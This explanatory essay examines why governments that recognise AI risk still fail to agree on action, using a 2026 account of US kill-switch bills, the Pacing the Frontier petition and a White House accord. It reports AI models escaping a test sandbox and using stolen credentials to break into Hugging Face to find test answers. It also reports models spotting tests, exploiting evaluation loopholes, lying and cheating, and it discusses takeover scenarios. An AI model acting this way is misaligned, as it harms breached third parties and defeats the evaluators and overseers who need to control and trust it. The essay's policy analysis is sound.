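# Why governments may recognise an AI risk and still not agree on what to do

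## Agreeing on a danger and agreeing on an action

Governments can accept that a technology is dangerous and still not agree on any law, treaty or order to deal with it. On 16 September 2026, Republican senator John Kennedy asked the US Senate to fast-track a bill requiring developers of advanced AI to install an emergency "kill switch", but fellow Republican Rand Paul blocked the request with a single objection. Paul instead offered a committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI, and Kennedy rejected this as more delay, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

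Paul objected that the Senate should not regulate an entire industry in a day without hearing from the people who work in it, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). He did not argue that the danger was imaginary. Kennedy had used unanimous consent, which passes a bill without a recorded vote unless a senator objects, so Paul's objection left the existing rules in place.

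Recognition of a risk means that enough decision-makers accept that a danger is real and serious, whatever remedy they favour. Public concern is a separate matter, and it is widespread. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported a late September poll of 2,140 American adults in which 64% held that view, including 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats. About eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority, but supporters of an audit, a kill switch or an outright ban could each say their measure serves that goal. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) described a poll from the same month in which most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but very few wanted AI stopped completely.

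Agreement on an action is much narrower than agreement on a danger. It means that enough of those whose consent is needed support the same concrete measure, on the same terms, at the same time. Political scientists use the term "veto player" for a person or body whose consent is needed to change the status quo, such as each senator when the Senate acts by unanimous consent.

A declaration of principles identifies a problem but leaves open what to do about it, so it falls short of an agreement on action. The Bletchley Declaration, which followed the 2023 AI Safety Summit in England, stressed that particular safety risks arise at the frontier of AI. The summit also led to a series of scientific reports, the latest of which is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it.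 By design, the report contains no specific policy recommendations, which probably helps explain how so many governments could take part.

A voluntary pledge comes closer to agreement on action, since it names steps. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed a one-page accord on internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor and a board committee to receive the reports. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) noted that the text contains no penalties or enforcement mechanism, and leaves open who picks the auditors and what standards they apply. The accord has no legal weight (Eastland, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*), though Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who signed it, said the same day that how to address the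 risks was "still under discussion" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

Convergence means that several governments adopt much the same measure within a short time, with or without a joint agreement. Governments have not converged just because they use the same terms or have opened new AI offices. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern advanced AI. Most had done relatively well at setting up institutions, but fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses.

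Acting "in time" means acting before the action loses its value, so a response that is quick by government standards can still be too late. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench a measure that does not work, while one that waits for conclusive data leaves society exposed. AI also changes while legislators deliberate. In the year to February 2026, the coding tasks that AI agents could reliably finish grew from those that take a human programmer under ten minutes to those that take about half an hour. By December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) was describing models that solve complex, multistep problems on their own.

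### Frontier models and the dangers at issue

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Such models write software, answer expert questions in science and, with access to tools, carry out long tasks under little supervision. The World Internet Conference defines them by capability and sets no fixed threshold for a model's size or the computing power used to train it, so the models that qualify keep changing. That works in a survey, but a company has to be able to tell from a statute whether the law covers it. Paul pressed this point when he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions.

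Bengio and colleagues sort the dangers into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes fraud, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Malfunctions include ordinary unreliability, but people are most alarmed by loss of control, in which a system acts on its own and nobody can reliably stop or correct it. Loss of control is no longer purely hypothetical. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, an AI development platform (Scripps News, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

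Systemic risks come from AI's wide use throughout society, even where no single system goes wrong. They include lost jobs, the erosion of people's ability to make their own decisions, and dependence on AI. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) point out that so many services rely on a handful of AI providers that a simultaneous failure could take down banking, healthcare and food distribution.

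### The proposed actions, from mild to strict

The proposals differ mainly in how much control they take from developers. Disclosure takes the least, because a developer publishes what its models can do and how it manages the risks but still makes every decision itself. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated such documents in 2025, mostly without any legal duty to do so. Incident reporting also requires developers to tell an authority when something has gone wrong or nearly has. This can help other developers avoid repeating an accident, though it cannot prevent the first one.

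In an audit, an outsider checks whether a developer's claims are true. An audit can't stop anything by itself, and what happens after a bad result depends on the law. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, would pair independent audits with a government power to step in when a model poses catastrophic risk.

When a model is tested before release, a bad result can still keep it off the market. The World Internet Conference recommends such testing for harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse, with the thresholds for dangerous capabilities set in advance. But Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so the tests could miss a dangerous capability.

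Blocking or shutting down a model requires somebody with the technical means to stop it and somebody with the legal authority to order it. Legislators who favour a kill switch may therefore still disagree about who should decide when to use it. Kennedy's bill would have left the switch with the companies. *U.S. Congress members propose an 'AI kill switch'* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that a House bill from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require developers of the most powerful models to build the means to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down".

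In a coordinated slowdown, developers hold back together, because one that slows down alone expects to fall behind. The heads of two leading AI companies told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that they were willing to slow down, and urged governments to agree on global rules. WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reports that US House Speaker Mike Johnson was content for companies to slow themselves but ruled out a government moratorium, saying the United States would lose its lead over China.

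A ban is the strictest option. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent one on superintelligence, which their bill defines as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill would also pause the most advanced development until a new federal department has written safety rules, require federal approval before any advanced system goes into use, and set prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations. Bills often combine several measures, so whether legislators support regulation in general is a poor guide to how they will vote.

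Chip export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced AI processors to other countries, do not fit on the same scale. They affect who can build a frontier model but do not require domestic developers to build one more safely. The exporting state can impose them without its rival's consent, although it may need help from other countries that make chips or chipmaking equipment.

Measures to make society more resilient are based on the assumption that dangerous models will exist anyway. Examples are faster repair of software flaws, screening of synthetic DNA orders, and manual backups for power grids. These measures require little of AI developers and nothing of rival states. They probably help more against a criminal with a capable model than against a system that has escaped all human control.

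Each action has its own deadline, which the table gives roughly.

| Action | Who decides whether a model goes ahead | When the action comes too late |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The developer | After officials and customers have had to decide without the information |
| Incident reporting | The developer | After the same fault has caused harm elsewhere |
| Audits | The developer, unless the law attaches consequences | After others have relied on claims that nobody checked |
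| Testing before release | The developer or a regulator, depending on the law | Once the model is in use, and especially once anyone can download it |
| Power to block or shut down | Whoever holds the power | Once copies run where nobody can reach them |
| Coordinated slowdown | Developers or governments together | Once the feared capability exists |
| Ban | The legislature | Once someone has built the system |
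| Chip export controls | The developer, if it can get chips | Once the rival has enough chips or makes its own |
| Resilience | The developer | After the harm, though it can still soften the next one |

### The argument from recognition to agreement

Many people reason, often without spelling it out, that once governments recognise the risk they will agree on the needed action in time. Written out in full, the inference relies on six premises:

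1. Those who are alarmed fear the same thing.
2. Enough of them prefer one remedy.
3. Those who can block that remedy consent to it.
4. The parties can share out its costs.
5. Rival states join, or the remedy works without them.
6. All of this happens before the action loses its value.

The argument fails if any one of its six premises fails, and none of them follows from alarm alone. Someone who fears an engineered pathogen and someone who fears mass unemployment can give a pollster the same answer and want quite different laws. A remedy with majority support still has to get past whoever can block it, and somebody has to accept the expense, delay or loss of authority it brings. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he wanted no part of international AI regulation, which matters a great deal for a worldwide slowdown but hardly at all for a domestic reporting rule. Action also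 takes time, and most members of Congress were due to leave Washington until after the November election the same week that the pressure on them rose.

If a premise fails, agreement is still possible, but recognising the danger no longer guarantees it. People sometimes support the same measure for unrelated reasons. Steve Bannon, an adviser to Trump, and Sanders, a progressive, both called for restrictions on AI at the same Washington event that month.

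Some arithmetic shows how quickly a chain of likely steps becomes unlikely. Suppose each premise has an 80% chance of holding and that the six are independent, so that the success or failure of one tells you nothing about the others. The chance that all six hold is then

$$0.8^6 \approx 0.26,$$

or about 26%. At 90% each the result is about 53%. To reach 80% overall, each step would need a chance of about 96%. One weak step does as much damage as several middling ones: five premises at 95% and one at 30% give 23%.

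The steps are not independent, though. The correct calculation multiplies together the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, and those chances may be far from 80%. People who fear the same thing are more likely to agree on a remedy. A single event can also affect several steps; Wilkinson and colleagues expect a crisis to both speed up decisions and weaken vetoes. Suppose, for illustration, that there is an even chance of a political climate in which every step has a 95% chance, and that otherwise every step has a 65% chance. Each step still averages 80%, but the chance of all six rises to about 41%.

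Dependence between the premises can also lower the chance that all of them hold. Winning over the last objector takes months, so getting everyone's consent may mean missing the deadline. Negotiators can save time by weakening the terms until nobody objects, but the measure they agree on may then no longer be the one needed to address the danger. If we know only that each of the six premises has an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all six hold could be anywhere from zero to 80%. It is zero if at least one premise always fails, and 80% if they all fail together or not at all.

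The 26% is therefore an illustration, not a forecast. Nobody measured the 80%, and the number of steps is partly arbitrary. Splitting each premise in two and keeping 80% for every half would lower the result to 7% with no change in the world. The calculation also covers only one remedy, while legislators have several to consider, and one may pass where another fails. A more useful estimate would take a specific measure, such as mandatory incident reporting, and give the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have succeeded.

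## Washington in 2026: wide alarm and no agreed bill

By September 2026 Congress had half a dozen specific measures against dangerous AI to choose from. More than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies had asked the government to help prepare for a possible slowdown, and the heads of three of those companies had said it was time for one. None of the measures had become law by the start of December. No other recent case comes as close to testing the argument that governments will agree on what to do once they recognise a risk, though the test is imperfect because the president called the warnings a hoax.

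### The warnings, April to September

On 7 April Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security holes that programmers had missed for almost twenty years. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the news pushed the Trump administration to act as the industry's gatekeeper. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that by late July officials had spent two months holding back some models and allowing the release of others, under few publicly visible rules. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided it had similar capabilities.

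On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a coordinated way to pause. In *When AI builds itself*, the company reported that its own model was writing more than 80% of the code added to its codebase. It warned that this trend could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. It said this would require several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree in advance on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who rules on disputes.

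Anthropic acknowledged that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and that a developer that cheats while the others wait could take the lead. The company expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, but nobody could yet verify that. It also proposed no trigger for a slowdown, so legislators who fully agreed with it would still have had nothing to vote on. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, another essay from that month, compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's tree-like creature who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

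Those warnings were mostly about what models might do. On 21 July OpenAI reported an actual escape. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had only just released, and a more capable research model had got out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the open internet. According to Nolan, they then used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's live systems to look for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and gone to the police before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. Axios names a second victim, Modal Labs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

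A week later, on 28 July, staff at the leading companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked only that the US government back an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argue that companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, as did Amodei. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

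The petition does not ask any company to slow down now, and it specifies no law, threshold or agency. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause, only the option of one. The signatories' personal comments vary a good deal. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity must coordinate to slow the race to survive. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wrote more cautiously of a "possible need" for coordination, and hoped that laboratories would start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. The large number of signatures is good evidence that people inside the companies were worried, but weak evidence that they would have backed the same bill.

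Politicians could also read more into the petition than it contained. On 4 August, when it had more than 1,300 signatures, Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed it in a statement, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026). He also used the statement to call for "clear, mandatory rules of the road", which the petition does not mention.

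The alarm peaked in the second week of September. OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra, and an unreleased OpenAI model had produced a proof of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved monitoring and alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend) well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

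On 12 September Amodei published an open letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for his change of mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown a swarm of agents hacking targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His plan had three steps:

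1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

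The other executives mostly agreed in outline. Altman promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. It was unclear whether competition authorities would let rivals slow down together.

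Legislators replied within hours, and The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) collected several of their answers. Representative Ro Khanna wanted a ban on self-improving AI, with civil liability and criminal penalties. Ted Lieu asked Amodei to certify that he could switch his models off. Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted GPT-6 Astra withdrawn from public use unless OpenAI could guarantee its safety. Sanders called for a pause on advanced development and a ban on superintelligence, as Common Dreams reported in *Hit the Brakes*. All four sit on the Democratic side and took the warning seriously. Khanna's and Sanders's demands overlapped, but a company could meet Lieu's without doing anything Khanna asked for. Amodei had written that pacing did not mean halting training.

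### What the bills would have required

No AI bill was close to a critical mass of support when Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reviewed the proposals on 15 September. The table also shows what had happened to each measure by the time the Senate left for the election.

| Measure | Main requirement | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Jay Obernolte, Republican; Lori Trahan, Democrat) | Large developers publish safety frameworks that address catastrophic risk; the Commerce Department takes charge; state laws on AI development give way for three years | No floor vote |
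| Testing bill (Josh Hawley, Republican; Richard Blumenthal, Democrat) | The Energy Department runs a programme to test advanced AI for dangers, including loss of control | No floor vote |
| Shutdown bill (Ted Lieu, Democrat; Nathaniel Moran, Republican) | Powerful models have a kill switch; the Department of Homeland Security can order a shutdown | No floor vote |
| AI Emergency Button Act (John Kennedy, Republican) | Advanced models sold in the United States have a kill switch, which the companies control | Rand Paul blocked it on 16 September |
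| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act (Mark Warner, Democrat) | An AI Safety Board | Ted Cruz blocked it on 29 September |
| Senate talks (John Thune and Cruz, Republicans; Amy Klobuchar, Democrat) | No published text; the draft builds on an earlier bill on AI innovation and accountability | At a standstill by 29 September |
| Superintelligence ban (Bernie Sanders, independent; Greg Casar, Democrat) | A permanent ban, and a pause on the most advanced development until a new department has written rules | No floor vote |

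Most of these measures are compatible. In a single act, Congress could have required the Energy Department to test models, the Commerce Department to collect safety frameworks and the companies to install off switches. Only the ban would have made much of the rest redundant. The sponsors could therefore, in principle, have traded support for each other's measures.

Each measure had trouble because its terms put off people who shared its aim. The FRONTIER Act had sponsors from both parties, and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing. But the bill lost the support of some AI safety advocates and some Democrats because its preemption clause would displace state laws. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, objected to a "light-touch" approach and to overriding the states with a weak federal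 standard. She wanted independent testing and strong federal rules, and she was not part of the Thune–Klobuchar talks.

The sponsors also trusted different institutions. Trahan praised her bill for putting AI safety in the Commerce Department, where the public could see the work, rather than in the national security agencies. Lieu and Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, while Kennedy would rely on the companies.

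Hawley and Blumenthal perhaps asked for the least. Hawley said that the administration was already doing some testing informally, which he welcomed, and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it". Their bill, which would largely make existing practice mandatory, had not reached the floor either.

### How the bills stalled

Kennedy asked for unanimous consent to his bill, rather than trying to build a majority, because it takes almost no time. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterm elections and probably also in the lame duck session, between the election and the start of the new Congress in January. He presumably left the switch with the companies to make the bill easier to accept. Paul still objected, warning that an open-ended mandate could reach even search engines, according to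 Anews.

By the morning of 29 September, the Senate's main bipartisan effort had also stalled. Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Klobuchar told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said he was "frustrated" that the two sides had not agreed on the bill. Any markup, in which the committee would amend the bill and vote on it, would therefore have to wait until the lame-duck session after the election. The same day, Warner asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, and Cruz objected. Warner promised to keep pressing for it but expected Congress to be away until after 3 November (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

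Cruz had spent weeks negotiating an AI bill before he blocked somebody else's with a single objection, so indifference doesn't easily explain his two roles that day.

Opponents gave several reasons, which do not all apply to the same bills. President Trump's were the broadest. On social media on 14 September, he called the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. On 29 September he promised never to stifle a technology that he expected to be bigger than the industrial revolution. He described a race with China that would have only one winner, Rugaber and colleagues reported.

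House Speaker Mike Johnson agreed that AI was "serious" and had to be safe, but he thought the warnings about human extinction were overstated. He wanted companies to regulate themselves and opposed a moratorium, citing the race with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the same argument, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, rejected Trump's word "hoax", but he also wanted industry to move first. He wanted something like a Manhattan Project in which industry would work out its own rules, and Congress could later write some of them into law.

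The argument about China is a serious objection to a unilateral pause but a much weaker one to most of the proposals in the table. A company can publish its safety framework, submit to testing or install an off switch and still train its next model. Strict testing or a shutdown order could delay a release and so make the company somewhat less competitive. But only Sanders's bill would have stopped frontier development outright, and Amodei, the most prominent advocate of slowing down, also rejected a halt. When leaders responded to calls for "guardrails" by ruling out a moratorium, they were mostly rejecting a proposal that had little support in Congress.

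Paul's objection applied better to the proposal, because the legal definition of advanced AI determines which systems any off-switch requirement would cover. Drafters can narrow a vague definition, but that takes longer than an afternoon of debate on the Senate floor.

Some legislators had reasons for not acting that were unrelated to the merits of regulation. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, pointed to the tight timetable and other legislation. Several senators said that their party's policy lunch on 15 September, at the height of the alarm, did not discuss AI regulation in any depth. Democrats expected to control one or both chambers from January, and WYSO reported that they appeared ready to wait, although Jeffries had called for "decisive congressional action immediately" only a day earlier. A party can be sincerely alarmed and still decline to compromise if it expects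 to write the law on better terms in four months.

### The White House accord

While the Senate was deadlocked, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord has four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine sets out:

1. Companies monitor what their models can do and whether they are aligned, in training and in use. This covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and companies should make sure that models do not break into systems in unintended ways.
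2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company acts on them.

The clause about breaking into systems is clearly a response to the summer's incidents. By then Anthropic and Meta, as well as OpenAI, had reported cases. The accord partly resembles Amodei's first step but is less demanding. He had proposed evaluators who work inside the company and can watch how it trains its models. Auditors under the accord assess whether controls are working, but the text doesn't guarantee them access like an employee's. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop the standards the text leaves open.

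Johnson called the accord, which has no penalties, "a statement of principles" and of voluntary commitments. Trump thought the companies would comply out of self-interest. He told reporters that "their companies are at stake" if something goes wrong and that they would police one another, according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. That argument may hold for failures that customers can see, but it is less convincing for risks that a company takes in private and that harm other people. The Anthropic staff who signed the petition had complained of the competitive pressure that pushes companies to take such risks.

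Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he did not name its members or explain its powers.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who had played down the fear of runaway AI, signed the accord alongside Amodei, who had warned that swarms of agents might take over the internet within a year. People evidently don't have to share a view of the danger to agree on a measure, at least if it requires little of each of them. The accord got its signatures in one day by leaving unsettled almost all of the questions that had stalled the bills. Its commitments could still be turned into law later, which is close to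 the order Tillis wanted, with industry rules first and legislation afterwards.

Amodei had argued in his September letter, quoted by The Indian Express in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, that companies should set voluntary standards in parallel with legislation because passing laws takes time and AI moves quickly. Critics doubted how much the companies wanted binding rules. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory third-party audits in several states, including Massachusetts. By mid-September, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic had both spoken in favour of independent checks, but a company can support an audit it arranges for itself and still oppose one that a state requires.

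### After the election

The election on 3 November did not produce an agreed bill. At the end of the month Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which still offered what he called an early outline of possible legislation. The outline had five elements: duties to assess risk, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The first two resemble parts of the bills already before Congress. The speed limits go further than any of those bills except Sanders's, although Amodei again described stopping or pausing AI as neither feasible nor desirable.

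Within about eleven weeks of his September plan, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, the one step in the plan that needed nobody else's consent. The federal law that would bind his competitors was still only an outline. Any existing bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Recognition, denial and disagreement

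If the people who mattered didn't recognise the risk, the case is weak evidence about whether recognition leads to agreement. The public was worried. In the late September poll that Labow reported, 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, so the president was out of step with a small majority of his own party. Many of the engineers were worried too, and so were legislators as far apart as Hawley and Sanders. But enough of the people with power over the outcome have to recognise the risk, and a president who can veto bills has more influence than a thousand petitioners.

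His administration's actions are hard to reconcile with a literal reading of "hoax", which would mean that he did not recognise the danger. It had already held back models from two companies because of what the models could do. Two weeks after the post, he signed an accord that lists biological and chemical threats and directs companies to stop their models from hacking. In late September his government also agreed with China on a channel for handling AI incidents. The post itself appealed to the government's existing powers over the companies, which would be odd if he thought there was nothing to control.

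He more likely accepted that AI can be misused and can malfunction, but rejected the claim that it might escape human control and, above all, the case for new law. The evidence is inconclusive. On the day of the accord he was still promising no guardrails, and he said of cooperation with China, "Why would I want to do anything?" People also sometimes deny a danger because they dislike the remedy it seems to require, which looks the same to an observer as honest disbelief.

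Denial of the danger helps explain why the White House chose a pledge over a law, and why Republican leaders who might have found floor time did not. It does not explain the disagreements over terms among people who wanted federal action. Democrats who all took the danger seriously asked for different things in their replies to Amodei on 12 September, safety advocates opposed the FRONTIER Act, and Cantwell stood apart from the Senate talks.

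The standstill between Cruz and Klobuchar is the most instructive event and the hardest to classify. Both said they wanted a bill, but Cruz had to consider what Trump would sign, and Klobuchar what her party might get by waiting until January. Their disagreement may therefore not have been only about remedies. Trump's hostility could have narrowed the terms Cruz could offer even if neither negotiator doubted the danger.

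If Trump had fully accepted the warnings on 14 September, the Senate would still have had only about two weeks, an unpublished draft, a dispute over state laws and a minority party with reasons to wait. A law before the election would still have been unlikely, but a modest one in the lame-duck session, perhaps Hawley's testing programme or a binding version of the accord, would have been much more plausible. If instead both parties had agreed on one bill while Trump's view stayed the same, he could have vetoed it, though he might well have signed something mild that overrode state laws, since his administration wanted that. Trump's position and the lack of an agreed bill were each probably enough to prevent a strong law that autumn, so we can't tell from the outcome alone which mattered more.

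## Different views of what the danger is

Even if Trump had fully accepted the warnings, he would have joined people who were alarmed about different things. Some expect humans to lose control of a superintelligent system. Others worry more about terrorists using a capable model, or about China getting the best models first. The remedy people favour depends heavily on which danger they fear, and a law that protects against one danger can make another worse.

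### Four diagnoses and their remedies

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence believe that nobody knows how to control such a system or is on course to find out before a company builds one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues make this case in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned for many years that advanced AI could end humanity. A model's behaviour depends on billions or trillions of numerical parameters set by training, rather than on rules that developers write line by line. No one can read these parameters well enough to know how the model will act in unfamiliar situations. Companies have not managed to stop current models from lying to users or cheating on tasks. If a superintelligent system failed similarly, humanity might not get a second chance to bring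 it under control.

Scher and colleagues therefore want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt that could last for decades. It would limit the size of training runs and ban some AI research, since better algorithms let developers train more capable models within the limit. They oppose waiting for clearer signs of danger because nobody can reliably predict which model will be the first dangerous one. Once it exists, governments would have to police everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains a new one.

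Amodei and many signatories of the *Pacing the Frontier* petition also fear a loss of control, but they think developers could solve the problem with enough time and testing. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) takes a similar approach to AI systems that speed up AI research and so help produce better systems. It suggests that governments develop ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres, and require companies to run some evaluations in isolated environments. It also cites the possible abuse of such powers and the drawbacks of delay as reasons for restraint in using them. On this view, a halt of several decades would lose benefits, such as treatments for neglected diseases, that careful developers could have delivered safely.

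These two camps mostly disagree about whether anyone can show that a system is safe before it is too late to correct it. Some developers hope that early AI systems will do much of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues call this an irresponsible gamble, because those early systems may already be beyond control.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to spread about as gradually as electricity or the internet did. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" argues for resilience to harm, whatever its source. For example, an email filter can catch a fraudulent message whichever model wrote it, whereas the model often cannot distinguish a fraudster's request from a marketer's. They also think that truly general AI would have to learn from long experience in the real world, which would limit how suddenly it could arrive. If they are right, drastic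 restrictions would sacrifice a great deal to prevent an unlikely takeover.

Their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, discusses why it is hard to find middle ground between this view and "AI 2027", a widely read scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent within a year. Scher and colleagues object that some technologies favour the attacker, possibly including biological weapons. Even where defenders win in the end, as they may in cybersecurity, attackers could have the necessary AI systems first.

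Other people think that losing to a rival is the greater danger. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *AI and the Future of National Security*). The drafters acknowledged the risk of imperfect alignment and chose speed anyway. They argue that a country that slows down alone doesn't remove the danger, because a rival can build the same system, perhaps less carefully, and gain a military advantage as well. The American lead is also small. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite Stanford's AI Index, which put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at about 3 points in 2026, down from 17 in 2023. Scher and colleagues accept that the halt they propose would give up this lead, but they think a superintelligence that nobody controls would threaten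 everyone, including the country that built it.

Better evidence could settle some of these disagreements, such as how quickly defenders can repair software, but not how much risk is worth taking. People who agree on the chance of human extinction could therefore still want opposite laws. Scher and colleagues regard even a 10% chance as plainly unacceptable, while Rinehart (2024), in *The Four Fault Lines in AI Policy*, argued that society should be willing to bear even large existential risks if advanced AI reduces mortality.

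### The same restriction seen from each side

A law against releasing the most capable AI models as open-weight models is probably the clearest example of a measure that looks protective on one view of the danger and harmful on another. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download the model, run it privately and alter it, and nobody can recall the copies.

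The halt that Scher and colleagues propose would go further than such a law. It would prohibit any new training run above $10^{24}$ computing operations. By their figures, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two well-known models whose weights anyone can already download, took about four and five times that much, so developers could no longer train new models on that scale.

Even this limit would not hold for long by itself. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. A developer who stayed exactly at the limit could then match DeepSeek-R1 after

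$$\log_3 4 \approx 1.26$$

years, or about 15 months. That is a large part of their reason for restricting research too.

Someone who thinks controlling AI takes time and testing has less reason to object to open weights in general, and could accept them for weak models. But publishing weights is irreversible, so on this view the developer should test a strong model especially thoroughly first and keep it private if the results are bad.

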